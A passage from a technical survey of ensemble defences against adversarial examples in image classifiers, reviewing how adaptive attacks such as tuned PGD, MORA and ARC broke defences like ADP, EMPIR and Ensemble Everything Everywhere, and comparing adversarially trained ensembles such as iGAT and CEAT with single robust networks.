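Here $J_m$ is member $m$'s cross-entropy, and the entropy $H$ measures how evenly the ensemble's combined output $\bar{f}$ spreads its confidence. The vector $u_m$ holds member $m$'s confidences in the wrong classes, scaled to length 1, and Vol is the volume that these vectors span. For two members, Vol² is $1-c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine between their vectors. It is 0 if both members put all their wrong-class confidence on "dog", and 1 if one puts it all on "dog" and the other on "deer". Because of the scaling, the loss rewards this difference equally whether the wrong-class confidence totals 20% or 0.2%. The loss does not use perturbed images or input gradients.

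The ADP paper reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 against a PGD attack of ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that this attack had converged, partly because ADP's accuracy at ε = 0.02 was 30.4%, higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained network. Iterative FGSM also tended to lower accuracy more than PGD, which differs only in starting from a random point instead of the original image.

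The small steps can explain why the random start weakened PGD. Ten steps of ε/10 move each input value by at most ε. If the sign of the gradient never changed, iterative FGSM would change every value by the full ε. PGD starts each value at a random offset between −ε and ε, so the average final change would be only 0.75ε.

Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the released ensemble at ε = 0.01, strengthening the attack in stages:

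| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD as the designers ran it | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| 250 steps, repeated three times per image | 7 |
| Boundary-following attack on the remaining images | 5 |
| Boundary-following attack, repeated | 0 |

Running PGD properly accounts for 41 of the 48 points. Accuracy levelled off at 10% after 250 steps for an ensemble that had no robustness at this budget.

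The boundary-following attack by Brendel, Bethge and others starts from an image that the ensemble already gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, the opposite direction from PGD. In this case, the starting image was one that PGD had altered by up to 0.15. Near the boundary, the top two classes have almost equal confidence, so the gradient is less likely to vanish. That may be why the attack succeeded on images where PGD had failed. The attack was not yet available to ADP's designers.

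ADP also gave no benefit in a test against an attacker who cannot see the parameters. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) had the attacker send training images to the ensemble, record its answers and train a substitute network on them. This substitute should resemble the defended ensemble more closely than a network trained on the original labels would. The attacker then made adversarial examples against the substitute and used them on the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, ADP did slightly worse than an undefended network, despite its slightly higher clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST the two were about equal. Mahmood and colleagues had no explanation for the CIFAR-10 result, but gradient masking cannot account for it, because the attack never uses ADP's gradients.

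BUZz, an ensemble in the same study, did help. Each member applies its own secret transformation to the image, and the ensemble flags the input as adversarial unless all the members agree. On CIFAR-10, its largest version did 66.7 percentage points better than an undefended network under a momentum attack. However, it lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on clean images, and the test depended on the transformations staying secret.

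EMPIR, a defence from 2020, combines networks that differ in numerical precision. On CIFAR-10, it takes a majority vote of three networks: one with ordinary precision, one with 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one with 2-bit weights and activations. Two-bit activations limit each unit to four output values. EMPIR's designers reported 13.5% accuracy at ε = 0.1 under 40 steps of PGD.

Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three members' confidences, ran 100 steps of PGD on that average and tested the resulting images on the real ensemble. Accuracy was 1.5% at ε = 0.031. Any perturbation within 0.031 is also within 0.1, so accuracy at the larger budget is at most 1.5%. The original attack had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 12% of the images.

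The average was an imperfect target, because fooling two of the three members decides the vote and the attack may waste effort on the third. Tramèr and colleagues knew this but tried the simple version first, and it was enough. Before publishing, they wrote to the designers of all thirteen defences in their study. Twelve groups acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one did not respond.

### Attacks that push on the wrong members

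An averaging ensemble can be wrong even when most of its members are right. Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and three members give the correct class, cat, confidences of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05. Two of the three answer "cat", but the average confidence in "cat" across all three is 0.38, so the ensemble answers "dog".

Wide margins limit this effect. If two members keep at least 0.75 confidence in "cat", the third cannot make the average favour "dog", even if its confidence in "cat" falls to zero. An ensemble that adds up raw scores has no such limit. A confidence of 0.75 corresponds to a raw-score gap of 1.1, so a third member with a gap of −3 would outweigh two members at that confidence.

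Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, found the same pattern in trained ensembles. With eight members, fooling three was often enough under averaging, and fooling two was often enough under summed raw scores. Their attack, also called MORA, weights each member by how fast the ensemble's lead for the correct class shrinks as that member's raw scores change. For an averaging ensemble of $N$ members, the weight of a member that is still correct is

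$$\lambda_m = \frac{s_2\,(1+s_1-s_2)}{\tau N}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the member's confidences in the correct class and the strongest wrong class, after dividing its raw scores by a temperature τ. A member that is already wrong gets a weight of zero. With two classes and a confidence of $p$ in the correct one, the numerator is $2p(1-p)$:

| Raw-score gap | Numerator at τ = 1 | Numerator at τ = 5 |
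|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.00009 | 0.21 |

The paper presents this reweighting as a correction to attacks that add up the members' contributions. But in a two-class problem, the gradient of the averaged confidence already contains the weights for τ = 1. Ordinary PGD on an averaging ensemble therefore gives a member with a gap of 1 over 4,000 times as much weight as one with a gap of 10. At τ = 5, which Yu, Gao and Xu used for averaging ensembles, the ratio is only 2.4, so much of the reweighting brings confident members back into the attack. When the ensemble sums its members' raw scores instead, ordinary PGD does treat all members equally, including those it has already fooled, and MORA only drops the fooled ones.

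Dropping a member as soon as it is wrong creates a problem of its own. In the cat example, the attacker needs the third member to be badly wrong, with a confidence of 0.05 and not 0.49. MORA deals with this by mixing the weighted raw scores $z_m$ with the ensemble's own output $z_E$:

$$L = J\left(\beta\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(\sum_m \lambda_m z_m\Big) + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{norm}(z_E),\; y\right)$$

$J$ is cross-entropy, and norm rescales each set of scores so that the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class is 1. The ensemble's output still depends on the fooled members, so that part of the loss continues to act on them. The attack runs 100 steps for each of five values of β from 0 to 1, then 100 steps targeting each of the nine wrong classes.

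Yu, Gao and Xu ran this attack on CIFAR-10 ensembles of ResNet-20 members that average their confidences. In the table, the baseline is either the accuracy that the designers reported or one that Yu, Gao and Xu reproduced. All figures are percentages:

| Defence and members | Baseline, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.01 | MORA, ε = 0.01 | MORA, ε = 0.02 | MORA, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
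| ADP, 3 | 29.1 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ADP, 8 | 20.2 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GAL, 3 | 19.5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GAL, 8 | 56.3 | 53.4 | 37.5 | 27.4 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| DVERGE, 3 | 47.4 | 44.5 | 30.6 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| DVERGE, 8 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.7 | 55.6 | 16.9 | 2.3 |
| TRS, 3 | 19.7 | 14.0 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| TRS, 8 | 23.6 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 15.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

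MORA lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack in every comparison at ε = 0.01, with fewer than a third as many steps. The largest difference was 10 points, for an eight-member ensemble trained with GAL.

That advantage almost disappeared when the ensembles summed raw scores. MORA then led AutoAttack by at most 0.9 points at the same budget. The eight-member GAL ensemble, for example, kept 30.7% accuracy under MORA and 30.9% under AutoAttack. This suggests that MORA's gains over AutoAttack come mainly from getting around saturated confidences. The MORA paper also attributes them to gradient diversity, and at one point wrongly describes ADP as penalising the cosine between gradients.

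The TRS rows are not evidence that MORA defeated the original defence, because Yu, Gao and Xu had to retrain TRS themselves and their version was weaker. Their three-member ensemble had a clean accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 86.7% in the original paper. Its accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 was 14.0%, compared with 50.5%, so most of the difference was there before MORA was applied.

The eight-member DVERGE ensemble kept real robustness at small budgets, but little was left by ε = 0.03, close to the usual budget of 8/255. Yu, Gao and Xu suggest that it was robust at small budgets because DVERGE trains members on adversarial examples made against each other, which resembles adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, they tested only the dropout method of Huang and colleagues, and accuracies were mostly at or near zero at ε = 0.01.

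Majority voting was the weakest rule in most of these tests, even though it forces the attacker to fool half the members at once. At ε = 0.01, MORA reduced the eight-member DVERGE ensemble's accuracy to 46.1% under voting, 55.6% under averaging and 60.5% under summed raw scores. This is probably because voting ignores margins, so a member that is barely wrong cancels out one that is confidently right.

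### Members chosen at random

Some ensembles pick one member at random for each input, which takes no more computation than running a single network. In 2020, Pinot and others reported that on CIFAR-10 such ensembles were about 15 percentage points more robust than a single adversarially trained network. The attacker cannot know which member the ensemble will pick, so the obvious attack is to run PGD on the members' average loss. With only a few members, the attacker can compute that average exactly.

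Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that maximising the members' average loss can fail as an attack even when every member is linear. Suppose two members have perpendicular gradients of length 1, each has a raw-score gap of 0.6 between cat and dog, and the L2 budget is 0.7. A step of 0.7 against one member fools it, so the ensemble is wrong half the time, and the average cross-entropy is 0.59. A diagonal step of the same length reduces both gaps to 0.11 and fools neither member, but the average loss is higher, at 0.64. An attacker who maximised the average loss perfectly would therefore conclude that the ensemble is robust.

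PGD in effect attacks a blend of the members, but the ensemble never uses that blend. Training for gradient diversity can make this worse. If the two members' gradients were exactly opposite, they would cancel and PGD would not move from the original image, although a step of just over 0.6 in either direction would fool one member. Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that adapting GAL or TRS to random selection can inflate measured robustness in this way.

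Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, ARC, attacks the members one at a time, starting with those the ensemble is most likely to pick. For each member, it finds the most effective direction and adds just enough of it to the current perturbation to fool that member, if the budget allows. It then rescales the result to fit the budget and keeps the new perturbation unless the expected accuracy has risen. They prove that if the members are linear and all classify the original image correctly, ARC finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists, though not necessarily the best one. They also tested two-member ensembles trained with Pinot's method on CIFAR-10, across five network architectures. Under ARC, these ensembles did worse than a single adversarially trained network.

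A later paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), tries to fix the weaknesses of random selection. It derives conditions under which random selection helps, gives a method for choosing the selection probabilities, and proposes a boosting algorithm to train the members. The adaptive tests of DRIFT, which picks one of four filters at random, averaged gradients over random draws, so they may also have missed perturbations that fool only some of the filters.

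Randomness can also defeat attacks that use no gradients. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, demonstrated this with models that they knew were not robust. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only that front end, for at most one pass through the data and with tiny updates. They also built ensembles that pick one of three such models at random. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The gradient-free attack is Square, the random search from AutoAttack. The last column shows PGD with gradients that skip the front end:

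| Model | Ordinary PGD (%) | Square (%) | PGD skipping the front end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0 | 1 | |
| Single network with front end | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Random choice of three | 2 | 76 | |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The front end masks the gradient that PGD uses, and random selection disrupts Square, presumably because Square compares scores from different members. An ensemble with both defences therefore appears robust to PGD and Square.

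When the classifiers behind the front ends were lightly adversarially trained, the ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under an extended AutoAttack, but adversarial examples made against the classifiers without their front ends reduced it to 18.2%. Boytsov and colleagues also note that AutoAttack gives only an easily missed warning when a model is random, and that its version for random defences has no gradient-free attack. AutoAttack can still work against random selection when nothing masks the gradients. For three adversarially trained networks with different architectures, it reduced accuracy to 47%, compared with 64% under PGD without gradient averaging.

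### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, builds an ensemble inside one network. The network receives noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, and linear classifiers attached to several of its layers each make a prediction. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from that class's scores. Finally, it takes one of the middle scores for each class, the third highest in the released code.

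An invented example with three layers, using the second-highest score, shows the purpose of the rule:

| | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 3, under attack | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The attacked layer's score for "dog" can determine the average, but it cannot determine the CrossMax output, however extreme it becomes. CrossMax also makes the gradient less useful, because the output for each class depends on only a few of the layers' scores, and a small change to the image can alter which ones.

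Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the defence from its released code. They attacked 100 test images at ε = 8/255, and replaced CrossMax with a plain average while making the adversarial examples. They then tested those examples on the complete defence:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
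|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on the version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More draws, more steps and a margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

When an image counted as misclassified if either this attack or a second one succeeded, the figures were 10.9% and 13.6%. With 100 images, their sampling error is about three points. The defence therefore seems to retain some robustness, but far less than its designers had claimed. The designers also reported higher figures for larger models and adversarially trained versions, but this evaluation does not cover those models because they had not been released.

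Fort and Lakshminarayanan had supported their claim by showing that attacks on a blank image produced recognisable features of the target class. Robust models often have this property, but a model can have it without being robust. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues also applied an existing test to the original attack code. The test retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found such an example in only 60% of cases, so it was too weak to support a claim of robustness.

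The first version of the evaluation allowed perturbations up to ten times too large, because it ran several attack stages in sequence and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. The corrected PGD attack saves its adversarial examples, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the original defence.

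### Checks for an evaluator

Plotting accuracy against the number of attack steps shows whether the attack has converged. The evaluator should also vary the step size, because an input value that starts at one edge of the perturbation budget has to move 2ε to reach the other. A flat curve shows only that more steps of the same attack will not lower accuracy further, as ADP's plateau at 10% illustrates.

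Restarting an attack from different random points can reveal that it gets stuck. Tramèr and colleagues note that several attempts per image can raise the success rate by ten percentage points or more. With a random ensemble, the evaluator has to test each finished perturbation on fresh draws. A perturbation that fools one of three members has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, although the ensemble still answers correctly two-thirds of the time. The evaluator can also introduce randomness by accident by leaving the software in training mode, which keeps dropout on.

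Comparing single-step and multi-step attacks can expose misleading gradients. If FGSM succeeds on an image where PGD fails, that is a warning sign, because PGD has more chances to find the same perturbation. A PGD success rate far above FGSM's can also indicate gradient masking, as it did for the ensemble trained only for low cosine similarity between its members' gradients. Adding iterative FGSM and momentum attacks reveals little more, because they work much like PGD and tend to fail where PGD does.

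With an L-infinity budget of 0.5 or more, every classifier should fail. Accuracy well above chance means the attack is not working, as with the error-correcting-code ensemble. Boytsov and colleagues found that their masked models still had some accuracy at ε = 1, where an attacker can replace any image with any other.

Gradient-free attacks are normally weaker than PGD, so a gradient-free attack that does better suggests gradient masking. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without a front end, Boytsov and colleagues measured 42% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 53% under a version that estimates the gradient from changes in the loss. Against a single network with a front end, the gradient-free Square attack did better than PGD, which exposed the masking. A failed gradient-free attack is weak evidence of robustness for an ensemble that chooses members at random.

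The evaluator should also run attacks that bypass the rule that makes the final decision. For votes and CrossMax, this means making adversarial examples against the members' average output and testing them on the real ensemble. For averaged confidences, it means attacking the raw scores, and for random selection, attacking the members both individually and together. If any of these attacks lowers accuracy much further than a direct attack does, the rule was only making adversarial examples harder for the direct attack to find.

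## Combining ensemble diversity with adversarial training

At a budget of about 8/255, adaptive attacks left almost nothing of the ensembles that relied on diversity alone. Most ensembles that keep substantial accuracy at that budget also use adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has just altered to fool it. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

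At each training step, PGD approximates the inner maximum by searching for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The optimiser then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The attack must start again after every update, so with seven PGD steps, each update takes eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

When the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is small, the inner maximum in adversarial training is roughly $J+\epsilon\|\nabla_x J\|_1$, so the training mainly shrinks the input gradient. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that penalising the gradient directly on ImageNet gave over 90% of state-of-the-art robustness with 63% of the compute. But in *TRS*, penalising the gradient's length and the cosine similarity between the models' gradients only at the original image left almost no accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.02$.

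### Attacking members separately or together

The members of an ensemble can each train on examples made against themselves, or PGD can attack their combined output and all of them can learn from the result. If member $i$ gives the correct class a confidence of $p_i$ and the ensemble averages these confidences, the joint loss has the input gradient

$$\nabla_x J_{\text{ens}} = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla_x J_i$$

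To first order, joint adversarial training penalises the length of this sum. The sum gets shorter when the members' gradients shrink or cancel, so the method already rewards gradient diversity. Training against separate attacks on each member rewards only shorter gradients, which suggests that an explicit diversity term should help more there. Yet in AdvEOAP, which attacks each member separately, the term added only 1.2 points under a strong version of PGD.

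Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They trained two wide residual networks jointly, trained another two separately and averaged their outputs at test time, and trained one wider network with about as many parameters as a pair. The members of each pair differed only in their random initialisation. The jointly trained pair was more robust than the wider network, and they attribute the advantage to attacking the ensemble during training, not to averaging separately adversarially trained networks. Their white-box tests used attacks of up to 500 steps but predate AutoAttack.

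Ensembles may not always have an advantage over one large network. In the margin-boosting experiments of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, one deeper network did slightly better under PGD attack than five jointly trained ResNet-18 networks of similar total size.

### iGAT and its error theory

Deng and Mu (2023) note in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* that adversarial training flattens the loss around each image, which makes it harder to separate similar images from different classes. They call two such images an ambiguous pair and prove that, on average, a two-member ensemble makes fewer errors on these pairs than a single network.

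Suppose a pair consists of a cat photo and a similar dog photo, and there are only these two classes:

| | Cat photo: confidence in cat | Dog photo: confidence in dog |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Member B | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.575 |

Each member gets a different photo right and narrowly misses the other, but their average gets both right. Averaging would not help if both members missed the same photo.

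The theorem assumes errors of this kind. For each image in a pair, a member must have at least a 42.5% chance of classifying that image correctly with a high score while misclassifying the other with a lower score. A member therefore gets exactly one of the two images right at least 85% of the time. If members are drawn independently, two of them err on opposite images at least 36% of the time.

Other assumptions limit the curvature of the loss and the size of certain combinations of weights. The theorem covers the errors of two fully connected networks on fixed images. It doesn't cover an attacker searching for one perturbation that fools both networks, so it doesn't guarantee robust accuracy.

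Their training method, interactive global adversarial training or iGAT, fine-tunes an existing ensemble. PGD attacks the combined output, and each resulting image goes to one member as extra training material. iGAT ranks the $N$ members by their confidence in the correct class and gives the image to the member of rank $r$ with probability

$$\frac{2^{N-r}}{2^N-1}$$

In an ensemble of eight, the most confident member receives the image 50% of the time and the least confident receives it 0.4% of the time. Deng and Mu want each member to keep improving on images it already handles fairly well, so that it still meets the theorem's assumption.

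iGAT also adds a penalty when the ensemble is wrong. If $h_{\max}$ is the highest confidence that any member gives to any class, the penalty is $-\log(1-h_{\max})$. Deng and Mu describe this as suppressing the worst wrong answer, but the formula as printed includes the correct class. If the only member that is right has the highest confidence, the penalty pushes that confidence down.

They applied iGAT to four kinds of ensemble, each with eight ResNet-20 members, at ε = 8/255. CLDL, the only one not yet introduced here, measures diversity using both predictions and loss gradients. These are percentages before and after iGAT, with averaged outputs:

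| Original method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 82.1 → 85.0 | 35.5 → 40.4 | 60.5 → 60.2 | 17.4 → 17.9 |
| CLDL | 84.2 → 85.1 | 37.0 → 37.1 | 58.1 → 59.6 | 15.5 → 14.4 |
| DVERGE | 85.1 → 85.5 | 39.2 → 39.5 | 63.1 → 63.1 | 17.3 → 18.6 |
| Synergy-of-Experts | 82.2 → 81.1 | 32.7 → 34.5 | 62.6 → 63.2 | 15.9 → 16.2 |

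The starting ensembles were presumably adversarially trained already, since DVERGE without adversarial training kept almost no accuracy at a similar budget. The abstract's "up to 17%" is a relative improvement for ADP under PGD, where accuracy rose by 6.6 points, from 39.6% to 46.3%. Under AutoAttack, the largest gain was 4.8 points, and five of the eight changes in accuracy were either gains of less than one point or losses.

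Deng and Mu tested the allocation rule only on the ADP ensemble and only under PGD. Accuracy was 46.3% with their rule, 42.6% with random allocation and 41.3% when the least confident member received each image, so allocation affected accuracy, at least under this attack. But they did not remove ADP's own diversity term or give every member all the images in any of these tests, so the results don't measure what diversity adds to adversarial training. They also do not compare their ensembles with a single network.

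### Collaborative Ensemble Adversarial Training

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, pay most attention to images on which the other members disagree. In an ensemble of three, if B is right and C is wrong, A's answer often decides the result. Their method, Collaborative Ensemble Adversarial Training or CEAT, uses PGD to alter an image $x$ into $\tilde x$ by attacking the whole ensemble. It then trains member A on

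$$\mathrm{CE}(f_A(\tilde x),y)+\lambda e^{\lambda|h_B(x)-h_C(x)|}\,\|f_A(x)-y\|^2+\mu e^{\mu|h_B(\tilde x)-h_C(\tilde x)|}\,\|f_A(\tilde x)-f_A(x)\|^2$$

Here $f_A$ is A's vector of confidences, and $h_B$ and $h_C$ are the other members' confidences in the correct class. The second term pulls A's output on the clean image towards the correct answer. The third penalises any difference between A's outputs on the clean and attacked images. The exponential factors strengthen these penalties when B and C disagree. B and C train in the same way.

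CEAT and iGAT can treat the same attacked image in opposite ways. Suppose three members give "cat", the correct class, these confidences:

| | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in cat | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Share of the signal in joint training | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| Chance of receiving the image in iGAT | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Factor on CEAT's third term (μ = 5) | 1.6 | 55 | 33 |

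Joint training and iGAT favour the member that already does well, which encourages specialisation. CEAT puts the most pressure on B and C, whose peers disagree strongly, so it could make the members more alike.

Li and colleagues trained an ensemble of three ResNet-20s and tested it at ε = 0.031. With λ = 1 and μ = 5, CEAT reached 85.7% clean accuracy and 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 59.9% and 27.7% on CIFAR-100. With λ = 5 and μ = 1, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 89.1% and AutoAttack accuracy fell to 46.7%. Mixing three architectures or adding a fourth ResNet-20 raised CIFAR-10 AutoAttack accuracy by at most 1.4 points over the original 51.8%.

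An ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the parts of the loss, though only under PGD and a momentum attack:

| Added to cross-entropy on attacked images | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.5 | 56.4 |
| Third term, without the disagreement factor | 83.1 | 59.7 |
| Third term, with the factor | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Both terms, without the factors | 85.3 | 58.4 |
| Both terms, with the factors | 85.7 | 59.3 |

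Most of the gain comes from the third term, which would work just as well on a single network. The disagreement factor is the only part of the loss that uses the other members, and it adds 0.7 to 0.8 points. Even this may overstate the value of collaboration. The factor is never below 1, so it strengthens the penalties overall, and a uniformly stronger penalty might have done as well.

In the first row, three members trained on attacks against the whole ensemble, with no diversity term, scored 56.4% under PGD. The best of the paper's six rival methods, which include ADP, GAL, TRS and DVERGE, scored 51.4%. This doesn't prove that diversity terms are harmful, because the training procedures differed. ADP, GAL and TRS used one optimiser for all members, while DVERGE and two others trained on attacks against individual members.

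The absolute figures may also be unreliable. If these are the usual ResNet-20 networks, the plain ensemble has about 0.8 million parameters, yet it scored nearly five points higher than Zhang and colleagues' ensemble of five much larger ResNet-18 networks under the same number of PGD steps. Better training may explain the gap, but a weaker attack could too. AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples for averaging ensembles, as it did for AdvEOAP. Neither Li and colleagues nor Deng and Mu report results under an attack designed for ensembles, such as MORA.

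### Letting one member decide

In *Synergy-of-Experts*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2022) keep the members specialised but do not average their predictions. Each member has a second output that estimates its own confidence in the correct class, and the ensemble uses the answer from the member with the highest estimate. If this choice were always right, one correct member would be enough, whereas a majority vote among three members needs two. The researchers prove that such an ideal ensemble does at least as well as a majority vote, but identifying the best member requires the correct label, which is unknown at test time.

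The members first train on attacks against each of them, then on attacks against whichever member is currently in charge. For each attacked image, the loss is a smooth version of the lowest loss among the members:

$$-\sigma\log\sum_j e^{-J_j/\sigma}$$

At σ = 1, this equals the cross-entropy of the averaged confidences minus a constant, so the loss is the same as in joint training. A smaller σ concentrates learning more on the best member.

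Cui and colleagues trained a separate CIFAR-10 ensemble of ResNet-20 members for each perturbation budget ε. The ensemble for ε = 0.03 had a clean accuracy of 80.2%. On 1,000 images, its accuracy was 47.8% under 50-step PGD with five restarts and 45.6% under an attack that also targeted the confidence estimates. An adversarially trained DVERGE ensemble scored 41.1% under PGD.

Deng and Mu's AutoAttack results for an eight-member version were much lower, at 32.7% with averaging and 18.4% when the ensemble took the highest confidence any member gave to each class. Neither rule is exactly the original one, but the second shares the max-margin rule's weakness of letting a single confident member decide. All the ensembles in their CIFAR-10 comparison did worse under the second rule than under averaging, with GAL's accuracy falling from 36.8% to 9.3%.

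### Single robust networks

Deng and Mu, Li and colleagues, and Cui and colleagues report no comparison with a single adversarially trained network of the same total size and training cost. Grefenstette and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues matched size approximately, but neither tested a gradient-diversity penalty. The nearest substitute is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack or a stronger attack. The single networks in this table are from its CIFAR-10 list of 2 April 2026, at ε = 8/255:

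| Model | Synthetic training images | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ResNet-20s, ADP with iGAT | none reported | 85.0 | 40.4 |
| Three ResNet-20s, CEAT | none reported | 85.7 | 51.8 |
| One ResNet-20 (2019) | none | 78.9 | 35.0 |
| One ResNet-18 (2022) | none | 85.7 | 52.5 |
| One PreActResNet-18 (2021) | 100 million | 87.4 | 58.5 |
| One WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 300 million | 93.7 | 73.7 |

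The leading result, in the last row, beat CEAT by 22 points. This gap doesn't measure the value of diversity, because the leading network has several hundred times as many parameters as three ResNet-20s and trained on far more images. The ResNet-18 trained without synthetic images is a fairer comparison, with about 11 million parameters compared with 2.2 million for eight ResNet-20s and 0.8 million for three. CEAT would therefore be unusually accurate for its size if its results held up under stronger attacks. The iGAT ensemble's lead of about five points over one ResNet-20 could come from diversity, additional members or newer training methods.

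None of the diversity methods discussed here appears in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 lists. The highest-ranked ensemble for CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS, was sixth, with 95.2% clean accuracy and 69.7% under attack. It combines a robust network with another classifier to balance robustness and clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the leading entry on 3 April 2026 was a single WideResNet-70-16, with 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% under attack at 8/255. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a single Swin-L network with 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

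Such rankings depend on the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that changing the L-infinity budget moved each of ten robust ImageNet models by at least two places in the ranking. A small lead at 8/255 may therefore disappear at another budget.

### Whether adversarial training aligns the members

Adversarial training may reduce the diversity that an ensemble needs. Networks trained without it can use many fragile patterns, so two members may rely on different ones. Adversarial training discourages the use of those patterns, and members limited to the remaining features may end up with similar gradients.

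The input gradients of adversarially trained networks do look more alike. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) describes them as loosely resembling the image, while those of ordinary networks are noisier. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* finds that the gradients of robust networks also look similar across architectures. But visual resemblance does not guarantee a high cosine similarity, because two gradients can both trace a cat's outline and have opposite signs at many pixels, in which case they would partly cancel.

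Transfer tests offer more direct evidence of shared weaknesses. Mądry and colleagues' hardened network suffered 62% as much damage from examples made against a separately trained hardened copy as from direct PGD, while examples made against an ordinary copy did almost no damage. The two hardened networks therefore shared many vulnerabilities, but nothing in their training encouraged them to differ.

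Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested whether this extends across architectures. They used a small perturbation budget of 4/255 and only images that every system compared classified correctly. Because a robust network resists both transferred and direct attacks, they divided the success rate of each transferred attack by that of a direct attack on the same target. Attacks could transfer better between robust networks with different architectures than between a robust and an ordinary network with the same architecture. Their highest figures were for purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches a classifier. Attacks on one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average, but all the purifiers fed the same classifier, so this is weaker evidence about separate ensemble members.

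These networks were trained independently, and joint training might make members' gradients less aligned. Li and colleagues report that attacks succeeded less often against CEAT's members, and transferred less often between them, than in rival ensembles. But more robust members would lower both rates even if their gradients were closely aligned. Neither Li and colleagues nor Deng and Mu report the cosine similarity between their members' gradients, so it is unclear how much alignment limits the benefit of adding members.
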